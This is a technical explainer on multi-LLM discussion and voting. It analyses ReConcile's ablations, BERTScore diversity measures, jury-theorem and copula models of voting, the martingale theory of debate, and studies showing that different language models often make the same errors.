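Replacing the three models with copies of ChatGPT caused the largest loss, lowering accuracy by 6.8 points to 72.2%. Weaker members can directly account for only about one of those points, because ChatGPT's first answers with the ReConcile prompt scored 71.0%, compared with an average of 72.1% for the three different models. The rest is plausibly a benefit of having different models, though the same experiment with three copies of Claude 2, which was stronger than ChatGPT, would have made a better case. The ChatGPT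 copies also scored below the 74.7% that ChatGPT reached with nine-sample self-consistency, so with only one model available, voting over independent samples looked at least as good as ReConcile's prompts, samples and weights combined.

Convincing samples had the next largest effect. To check whether the selection mattered, the researchers replaced them with random human explanations, which had not necessarily corrected a model's mistake. This version scored 75.0%, barely more than the 74.5% without samples. In the same test, discussion between copies of ChatGPT scored 66.7% without samples, 68.7% with random explanations and 69.5% with convincing ones. Choosing explanations that had corrected a model's answer therefore seemed to add 4 points in ReConcile but only 0.8 in discussion between copies of ChatGPT. Both estimates are uncertain, though a smaller effect among copies of one model is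 unsurprising.

These figures complicate the case for discussion. Without convincing samples, ReConcile still used three different models, two or more rounds of discussion and a weighted vote, but it scored 74.5%, about the same as nine votes from ChatGPT (74.7%) or one answer from Claude 2 with eight examples (74.0%). Only the version with convincing samples scored clearly higher. In one example from the paper, where the prompt has no samples, the three models keep their original answers through every round. In another, with samples, Bard and Claude 2 both start with the wrong answer and then correct it. These examples are consistent with the samples making models more likely to change their answers, but two hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern.

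Even so, the 4.5-point loss combines the samples' effect on discussion with any effect on the models' first answers, because the samples are in the first prompt as well. ChatGPT scored 67.3% when given a question alone and 71.0% on its first answer in ReConcile. Bard went from 69.3% to 71.7%, and Claude 2 stayed at 73.7%. On average, the models improved by 2 points before any discussion. Some of that gain may come from other differences in the prompt, such as the request for a confidence rating, but the samples could have provided a good part of their benefit before the discussion began.

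Removing the confidence ratings from both the discussion and the vote lowered the score by only 1.3 points, well within the noise. The round-by-round table helps separate the two uses, because it reports unweighted majority votes from runs in which the models still read each other's ratings. After two rounds, the majority vote scored 77.1%, close to the 77.7% of the version without ratings. If the ratings helped at all, they seem to have helped as voting weights rather than as information for the other models.

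The models' confidence ratings were a poor way to choose a single model's answer. Taking the answer of whichever model stated the highest confidence gave 72.7% accuracy on the first answers, a point below Claude 2 alone, and 74.7% after two rounds of discussion. A model's rating apparently held some information about whether it was right, but not enough to justify ignoring the other two models.

The advantage of the weighted vote may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers describe no separate set of questions for choosing their weight table. Picking the best of several similar tables on a small test favours one that scored well by chance. The chosen table scored 79% on StrategyQA and 85% on GSM8K, compared with 76% and 83% for an unweighted vote. The results on the other benchmarks don't have this problem.

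### Panels with a stronger member

In another experiment on StrategyQA, GPT-4 replaced ChatGPT on the panel. GPT-4's score rose from 79.0% on its first answers to 89.0% after three rounds of discussion with Claude 2 and Bard. Claude 2 improved from 72.0% to 79.3%, and Bard from 75.0% to 77.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a strong model can learn from weaker ones. For comparison, discussion between copies of GPT-4 reached 78.0%, and GPT-4 with Self-Refine reached 83.7%.

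The Self-Refine result makes the ten-point gain less striking. GPT-4 scored 75.6% on the plain question and, unlike ChatGPT, improved by revising its own answers, gaining 8.1 points without any other model. Part of the remaining difference between ReConcile and Self-Refine existed before the discussion started, because ReConcile's first prompt had already raised GPT-4 3.4 points above its plain score. But GPT-4 gained only 2.4 points from discussion with copies of itself, so the weaker models may have contributed something that the copies did not.

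The 89.0% is GPT-4's score, not the team's. Claude 2 finished almost ten points lower, so the two models must still have disagreed on about one question in ten after three rounds. A simple majority vote would let Claude 2 and Bard outvote GPT-4 on such questions. The researchers acknowledge that the weighted vote tended to follow GPT-4 instead, which is partly why they chose models of similar ability for their main experiments. When one model is clearly better than the others, a user might do better to show it their answers and take its revised answer without a vote.

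On MATH, the panel included DeepSeekMath, an open model trained for mathematics. ReConcile scored about eight points higher than either DeepSeekMath or GPT-4 alone. Its lead was smaller on all five main benchmarks, where the strong single model used for comparison was Claude 2 with eight examples. A specialist may well make different mistakes from a general model, which helps a panel.

### Whether the models were really diverse

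Chen and colleagues attribute much of ReConcile's success to the diversity of its models. As further evidence, they compared the models' responses and found that different models wrote less similar text than copies of one model did. They measured similarity with a metric based on *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), which was designed for comparing machine translations with human ones.

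BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. For every token in one text, it finds the most similar token in the other and averages these best matches. If xᵢ and yⱼ are the vectors of the two texts, scaled to length one, and the first text has n tokens, the average is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ · yⱼ

The same calculation in the other direction gives P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). Because the vectors reflect meaning, "foreign cars" and "imported cars" match well. A low score between two explanations suggests that they contain different information, which is relevant to discussion because a model can learn more from an explanation with new facts than from a paraphrase of its own.

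But a panel benefits when its models make different errors, and the similarity of their texts is a poor guide to that. In the Mount Fuji question, two models could both overestimate the depth of the Sea of Japan, one in a brief calculation and the other in a long paragraph about geography. Their texts would get a low BERTScore similarity, but a vote would count the same error twice. Two other models could write sentences that differ only in the depth they give and reach opposite answers, and their texts would get a very high score.

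Several studies have found that similarity scores of this kind can miss small but decisive differences. Zhang and colleagues themselves report that BERTScore gave a high score to a translation that replaced Monday with Tuesday. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found that it responds to changes in important content words but is less sensitive to smaller errors, especially when the two texts have similar wording or style. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews experiments in which such scores stayed high after a sentence was negated, a serious weakness for yes/no questions. *FinNuE* (2025) shows a similar problem with numbers, using financial sentences that differ only in a percentage. A pair 36 percentage points apart scored 0.976, higher than the 0.964 for a pair 0.44 points apart.

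The size of a BERTScore difference is also hard to interpret. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, so good and bad matches get similar numbers. Users can rescale the scores to widen that range. In an example from PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled their scores or which language model produced the vectors, so readers can tell which of two diversity figures is higher but not whether the gap is large.

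The first answers on StrategyQA are a more direct test. The three models were right 71.0%, 71.7% and 73.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 81% of the questions. The actual vote was right on 74.2%, hardly better than Claude 2 alone. The models were often wrong on the same questions, however different their explanations looked. Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key. When the key is wrong, as it was on the question about Venus and the densest planet, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong.

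## What mathematical models say about voting and discussion

On StrategyQA, ReConcile's three models gained much less from a majority vote over their first answers than they would have if their errors had been independent. Probability theory can explain gaps like this one. It also predicts that discussion doesn't make models more accurate on average if they only count each other's answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

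In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of n voters picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others. With three voters, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 5 voters | Very many voters |
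|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | close to 100% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | close to 0% |

Adding voters makes the more popular answer more likely to win. Each extra pair of voters therefore makes the majority more reliable if each voter has a better than 50% chance of being right, and less reliable if that chance is below 50%.

When the voters are repeated samples from one language model, p is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and it can vary a lot between questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on three quarters of a benchmark's questions and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority vote over three samples raises the 90% to 97.2% and lowers the 10% to 2.8%, so the expected score is 73.6%. It would be 78.4% if the model had a 70% chance on every question. More samples can't raise the expected score above 75%, because the vote becomes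 almost certain to get the hard quarter wrong.

### More than two possible answers

With more than two options, an answer can win without a majority, so the 50% threshold no longer applies. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough panel of independent voters will almost certainly choose the correct answer as long as it is the single most probable one. For example, suppose each voter picks the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. With ties broken at random, three voters choose correctly 44.6% of the time and five voters 50.5%. On a two-option question, three voters who are each right 40% of the time choose correctly only 35.2% of the time.

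Their theorem gives a minimum for the vote's accuracy. Let K be the number of options, N the number of voters, and Δ the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most popular wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

In the example, Δ = 0.15 and K = 4, so the guarantee applies only to panels of at least 178 voters and does not cover a panel of three or five. Choi and colleagues also give a lower bound on the vote's accuracy for panels of any size whose members are each right with probability p > ½, 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, this bound is only 33%, while the vote's actual accuracy is 83.7%. The bounds help show that the vote improves as N grows, but they are poor estimates for panels of realistic size.

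The result also works in reverse. If a misconception is the most probable answer, a larger panel will choose it more reliably.

### The effective number of votes

Condorcet's voters are independent, and language models often aren't. Let r be the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Suppose all pairs in a panel of n members have the same r, and each member's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) has variance σ². The share of members who are right then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent members it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

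m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, three members are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and ten members to 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent votes.

The formula also covers the model for which three quarters of the questions are easy and a quarter are hard. Its samples are independent on any one question, but across the benchmark they tend to fail together, with r = 0.57, so three samples are worth 1.4 independent votes. This number is a guide to how much independent information the panel holds, but the vote's accuracy also depends on how often the whole panel fails at once.

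### A ceiling on what voting can gain

To calculate accuracy, one needs a fuller description of how errors coincide. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a Gaussian copula, which links the members' errors through correlated normal variables. On each two-option question, member j gets a score

Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξⱼ

where U and ξⱼ are independent standard normal variables. All members share U, which one can think of as how easy the question is for language models in general. The term ξⱼ is particular to the member. A member answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold τ, chosen to give it the right overall error rate.

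The parameter ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. It is usually larger than r, the correlation between the errors. For members who are wrong 30% of the time, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

Once U is fixed, the members' errors are independent, so Condorcet's reasoning applies to that question. A very large panel gets the question wrong if each member's chance of error is above one half, which happens when U is below τ/√ρ. For members with accuracy α, the error rate of an unlimited panel is therefore

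Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The best possible accuracy is one minus this:

| Accuracy of each member | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88.0% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 92.4% |

At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited panel of members who are each right 70% of the time reaches only 77.1% accuracy, less than three independent voters would. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 models on medical questions. A copula fitted to those models also reproduced fairly well how often several of them failed at once, though it had not been fitted to match that frequency.

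The ceiling holds for every rule that uses only the answers of equally accurate, equally correlated members. Confidence ratings could help a group exceed it if they give information about the particular question that the answers don't contain. Discussion could too, because it changes the answers.

### Choosing the members

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, for two-option questions, the best panel of k models consists of the k most accurate if all errors are independent and every model is right more than half the time. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model may contribute more to the panel than another strong one that fails on the same questions as the models already on it.

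Their selection rule uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It starts with the model whose answers carry the most information about the correct answer. It then repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most information beyond what the panel already has. If a model's errors don't depend on which of the two answers is correct, its contribution is:

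information in its own answers − overlap with the panel's answers + dependence between its errors and the panel's errors

The plus sign before the last term is surprising, but related errors can be informative. If model B makes mistakes only on questions that model A also gets wrong, then B must be right whenever the two disagree.

Turkmen and colleagues tested the rule on 8,366 true/false items made from medical exam questions. The rule first selected two OpenAI models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added one model each from Qwen, Moonshot and Google. A version that only penalised overlap selected two models with about 66% accuracy as its second and third members. The full rule's best panel, with five models, had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 17%, so the best panel improved on it by less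 than a percentage point.

The rule also needs thousands of questions with known answers. In these experiments, the software combined the chosen models' answers by picking the label that had been more common for each pattern of answers. With 13 models there are 8,192 patterns, and many rarely or never appear in the data. On true/false items from MMLU, the error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all 13.

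### Discussion as counting answers

Choi and colleagues also model what happens when the members read each other's answers. Each member has a positive number, called a count, for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of its total count, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that belief. (Formally, the member draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then uses them to draw an answer, which gives the same overall chances.) After each round, each member adds one to an answer's count for every member that gave that answer, including itself.

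Suppose all five members of a panel have a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each member's belief in the correct answer is 3/5 = 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right and two wrong. Adding these to each member's counts gives 6 and 4, so the belief is still 0.6.

In general, let p be a member's belief in the correct answer and A its total count, so that its count for the correct answer is pA. It reads n answers. If their authors' average belief in the correct answer is also p, it expects to see np right answers, and its expected new belief is

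(pA + np)/(A + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If a language model's belief in the correct answer behaves this way, it can rise or fall in any particular discussion, but the changes cancel on average. Discussion then doesn't make the average member more accurate, and any advantage over a single answer comes from the vote.

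### Why the vote can get worse

The members' average accuracy can stay flat while their answers become more alike. In the example, all five members read the same five answers, so they all move to the same new belief:

| Right answers in the first round | Probability | New belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
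| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |

The probability-weighted average of the new beliefs is exactly 0.6, but the discussion lowers the vote's accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%. It creates a correlation of 0.05 between the members' errors, which makes their five votes equivalent to about 4.2 independent votes.

The loss is larger if the members give their initial beliefs less weight. Starting counts of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same initial belief, but the five new answers have much more influence, and the vote's accuracy falls to 64.6%.

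### How well the counting theory fits

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five copies of a model over five rounds of discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accuracy barely changed on most of the question sets. On medical questions, it was 80.2% in both round 1 and round 5. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, a drop that would be unusual for a martingale.

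The lines also seem to start after the first exchange of answers. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic was 54.0% in round 1, compared with 81.4% for a single independent answer in the same paper. If round 1 is the first round of discussion, as the paper's numbering suggests, the largest change happened before the flat part of the lines.

A flat benchmark average is weak evidence for the theory, because discussion could correct errors on easy questions and introduce just as many on hard ones. The average would then stay the same even though the belief on each question drifted steadily.

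The result depends on a few assumptions:

- Members count answers and don't weigh the arguments for them.
- The answers a member reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own.
- Members respond in proportion to the support for each answer.

A real model might instead adopt the majority's answer. If all five members in the example did this, their individual accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, the accuracy of the first vote. The final vote would also be 68.3% accurate, so discussion would make every member more accurate without improving the team's answer. An experiment that reports only the members' accuracy can therefore make discussion look more useful than it is.

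The theory also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't cover open-ended writing, which has no such list and where quality is a matter of degree. Discussion could therefore improve creative work, but this gap in the theory isn't evidence that it does.

### Shared misconceptions and echo chambers

In the counting theory, a popular answer has no more pull than its share of the votes. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe a stronger effect. They assume that a model infers a hidden concept θ from everything it reads and then answers according to that concept. If z₁, …, zₙ are the responses from the previous round, the probability of a new response z is proportional to

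Σ_θ P(z | θ) · P(question | θ) · P(θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

Without the responses z₁ to zₙ, this would be the model's answer based on the question alone. Each response multiplies each concept's weight by how well that concept explains the response.

A model might read the question about Mount Fuji and the Sea of Japan as a comparison of height with depth, which is the right concept, or as a question about where the mountain stands, which is the wrong one. Suppose that, from the wording alone, it gives the right concept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. It then reads three responses saying that Mount Fuji is on land, each twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. The weight of the wrong concept becomes 0.4 × 2³ = 3.2 against 0.6, so the model gives it a probability of 84%. Adding one response that is twice as likely under the right concept only lowers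 this to 73%.

The multiplication treats each response as independent evidence. If all three responses came from models that had learned the same mistake from similar training data, together they would provide little more evidence than one.

Estornell and Liu prove that as more responses express one concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next answer, regardless of the question. They also prove that when the panel consists of copies of one model, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the panel grows. They call this an echo chamber. They define a misconception as a false concept that, according to the model, explains more than half of the questions about some true concept better than the true one does, and prove that the panel's expected accuracy after discussion falls as more members share a misconception.

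The limits involve very large panels, whereas ReConcile has three members, at most two of whom agree when discussion starts. The direction of the effect could still matter at that size. In an experiment with four models, Estornell and Liu chose an answer at random and varied how many of 11 responses supported it. Models were more likely to give that answer when more of the responses did, even though its popularity was unrelated to whether it was correct.

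Their main remedy is to remove near-duplicate responses before the next round, so that models read a more varied set. This weakens a shared misconception, but it would also weaken a correct majority. The method depends on software that can tell when two texts express the same idea, and Estornell and Liu acknowledge that such software works poorly for arithmetic.

### When a right answer can spread

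In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use the same hidden-concept framework to argue for discussion. They analyse panels that contain a correct seed, which is a response that fits the true concept better than any false one. They prove that expected accuracy in the next round is higher with a seed than without one, and that under further conditions discussion beats a vote over the first answers.

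In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue that the two theories are compatible because discussion neither helps nor hurts when the models are interchangeable, but helps when one has a recognisably better response (a seed). They therefore propose consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. If the first model is uncertain on a share u of questions, the consulted models supply a seed on at least a share s of those, and reading a seed raises the chance of a right answer by at least d, then accuracy rises by at least u × s × d. With u = 0.3, s = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the gain is at least three percentage points.

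However, the proof assumes that reading a good response helps and that consulting others does no harm on average when none of them has a good response, which are the main points in dispute. The seed theorem also only compares panels that have a seed with panels that don't, so it would still hold even if a round of discussion lowered accuracy in both.

ReConcile's stopping rule fits this theory quite well. On a yes/no question, any disagreement means at least one model is right, so every discussion starts with a candidate for the seed. With more options, the models can disagree and all be wrong. A correct response isn't always a seed, because a model that answers "yes" about Mount Fuji for a bad reason may not convince anyone.

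### Which assumptions ReConcile tries to break

In ReConcile, models can judge each other's explanations as well as count votes. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this to the counting theory as a private critique, in which each member adjusts its belief after reading the arguments. Belief in the correct answer rises from round to round if the critique favours that answer on average, and falls if models find fluent but wrong explanations more convincing. Convincing samples are meant to make the critique favour the correct answer, but a model might use what it learns from them to argue more persuasively for a wrong one.

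*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* extends the counting theory so that members add a larger amount for an answer stated with more confidence. Suppose the panel with counts of 3 and 2 sees three right answers and two wrong ones. If each right answer adds 1.2 and each wrong one 0.7, belief in the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.66. Belief drifts towards the truth only if confidence is higher for right answers, and it would drift the other way if models were most confident when wrong.

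Turkmen and colleagues show that, for independent voters on a two-option question, the ideal weight in the final vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. On a single question, the voter's confidence can replace p if it is accurate. In the Mount Fuji example, models B and C answered no with confidences of 0.85 and 0.75. Their odds of being right, 17 to 3 and 3 to 1, multiply to 17 to 1, so model A's "yes" should win if its confidence is above 17/18, or about 0.944. ReConcile's weight table gives a tie if A's confidence is 0.95, which is close to that threshold. The table is further from the ideal at low confidence. If a voter's confidence is accurate and below 0.5, its vote should count against its own answer, but ReConcile gives it a weight of 0.1 in favour.

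Using different models breaks the assumption that the members are interchangeable, but that alone doesn't make discussion helpful. Suppose three models have counts of 4 and 1, 3 and 2, and 2 and 3, so that their beliefs in the correct answer are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. After a round, their expected beliefs are 0.725, 0.6 and 0.475. The weakest model has improved and the strongest has got worse, but the average is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected average stays the same whenever all the members read every answer and have the same total count. The average improves if the stronger model has the larger total, because it then moves less when it reads the others, and falls if the weaker model has the larger total.

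Using different models can also make it more likely that at least one of them starts the discussion with the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* tries to get this benefit from copies of one model, by sampling extra answers and starting the discussion with the most varied selection. Its proof assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely, which can be false on easy questions. If six of eight samples are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the most varied selection of three contains one right answer and two wrong ones.

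The counting theory predicts that discussion won't change the models' average accuracy, but the average for ReConcile's three models rose nearly five points on StrategyQA. Models switching to the majority answer could explain about two of those points. The explanations and confidence levels they shared might account for the rest, but so could chance.

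## How often different models make the same mistake

To find out how often models share errors, researchers give many models the same questions separately and compare the wrong answers. Errors overlap among ReConcile's three original models, and also among the hundreds of others that researchers have compared.

### Comparing wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. It used published answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, where each question has four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if both models picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13%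 by chance.

Overall agreement between two models mostly reflects their accuracy, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. A high agreement rate between good models is therefore weak evidence that they make the same mistakes.

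The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong doesn't account for how often both are wrong. Two models that always pick the same wrong option but are both wrong on only 1% of questions are much less of a problem than two that match 60% of the time and are both wrong on 20%. The measure is useless on yes/no questions, such as those in StrategyQA, because two wrong answers always match.

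When both models in a pair were wrong, some pairs gave the same wrong answer much more often than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 13 points more often than an average pair. Different brand names don't guarantee different models, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

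Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that uses all the questions but subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two answers match if each is drawn from its model's probabilities for the options. Chance agreement assumes that the models are right independently of each other and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has K options, it is

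p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(K − 1)

For two models with p = 0.8 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28. A score of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. This supports the trend Kim and colleagues found, but both teams took data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent.

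Results were less uniform in a small test of newer models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 shared more wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 than a stricter chance baseline predicted, but not clearly more with the larger Opus 4.7.

### Forecasts and estimates

Multiple-choice tests can push models towards the same few wrong options. Different models' errors are also correlated on questions with numerical answers, which don't have this problem.

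Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.77 on average across the three pairs of models. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, so Spiro removed the questions that all three got right with extreme confidence, and the correlation was then 0.78.

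The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share mistakes. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because both are 50 percentage points too high whenever the answer is no and 50 too low whenever it is yes. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that were hard to predict. Spiro compares it with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other research on different questions. The models' average bias is easier to interpret. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they all make in the same direction.

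In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions, before any discussion. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer of 100 when the truth is 1,000 is an error of −1. After averaging each model's errors on each question, they found a mean correlation of 0.83 between models.

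Some of the true answers were as large as 10⁹⁰, and a few enormous errors can dominate an ordinary correlation. Using ranks, capping the errors or leaving out the extreme questions lowered the correlation to between 0.64 and 0.67. The models also shared a tendency to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. Removing this trend as well left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, so neither the extreme questions nor the shared tendency explains most of the shared error.

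Different models still gave more varied information than copies of one model. The formula for effective votes counts thirty answers from different models as about 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.10 for thirty from a single model. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and none used extended reasoning, so the exact values may not apply to frontier models.

### The vote and the at-least-one-correct rate

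Two benchmarks show how shared errors affect voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 359 bioengineering questions.

| | Colombian law | Bioengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% (all 15 models) | 90.0% (top 3), 91.1% (top 5 or top 7) |
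| At least one model right | 98.4% | 99.7% |

On Colombian law, the vote got 19 more questions wrong than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, and report that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models that picked their wrong options at random would already average 67%.

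The panel's membership probably mattered too. Eleven of the 15 models scored 80.3% or less, and each one's vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat all eleven, and it beat the panel's 74.6% average, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. A vote among the four strongest models would help separate the effect of shared errors from that of weak members, but the paper doesn't report one.

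At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, 14 percentage points more than the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but has no way to pick it out. The 98.4% figure doesn't establish this, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, and 21 models would do so 99.8% of the time. Adding a model, however bad, can never lower the share of questions that at least one model gets right.

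The share of questions that at least one model gets right is still the upper limit on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' independent answers. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared this limit with the accuracy of the best single model in a pool of 15 that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of standard benchmarks, Opus 4.8 scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right 96.7% of the time. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 85.0% and 97.0%.

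Chen then tried to close the gap on the easier mixture by routing each question to one model. The best of four routers gained half a percentage point over the best single model, well within the margin of error. Another router, which used GPT-5-mini to choose, sent every question to the same model. The questions seemed to contain little information about which model would be right when the others were wrong.

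Without answer options, all the models fail on the same question more often. When Chen asked GPQA questions this way, all the models failed on the same 12.7%. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, all 67 models in a larger pool, including GPT-5.5, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Turkmen and colleagues had found that one kind of copula fit medical questions fairly well, but here the same kind, given the correlations between pairs of models, implied only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a few wrong answer keys could explain some of the difference, but pairwise correlations can also mislead for a mathematical reason.

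Suppose models A, B and C answer four yes/no questions. The table lists the models that get each question wrong in two different panels:

| Question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, C |
| 3 | B | B, C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both panels, each model is right on half the questions, and each pair fails together on one question in four, as independent models would. But the vote is right on three questions in Panel 1 and only one in Panel 2, even though at least one model is right on three questions in Panel 1 and on all four in Panel 2. So neither pairwise correlation nor the at-least-one-correct rate can replace testing the vote itself.

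### Why the errors coincide

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a widely repeated falsehood can reach all the models. Spiro also suggests that training on human feedback and similar architectures may make models converge. None of these studies isolates a cause. Goel and colleagues made a preliminary comparison with Mamba, a different architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more varied. They also found that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

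The questions can also produce matching errors. On Colombian law, models tended to choose a concrete option when the correct answer was something like "none of the above". Other questions depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, or on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Models from different companies would fail on these even if they had learned from completely different texts.

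In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and tried to account for tempting wrong options. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly the wrong options on each question attracted models in general. Pairs still made the same mistake more often than this estimate predicted. The correction doesn't fully account for question difficulty, so some of the excess may come from models failing on the same hard questions.

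Models may also favor certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found this by rotating the answer options for 24 models and checking whether errors followed the letter or the content. The pattern came largely from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little about the errors stronger models share.

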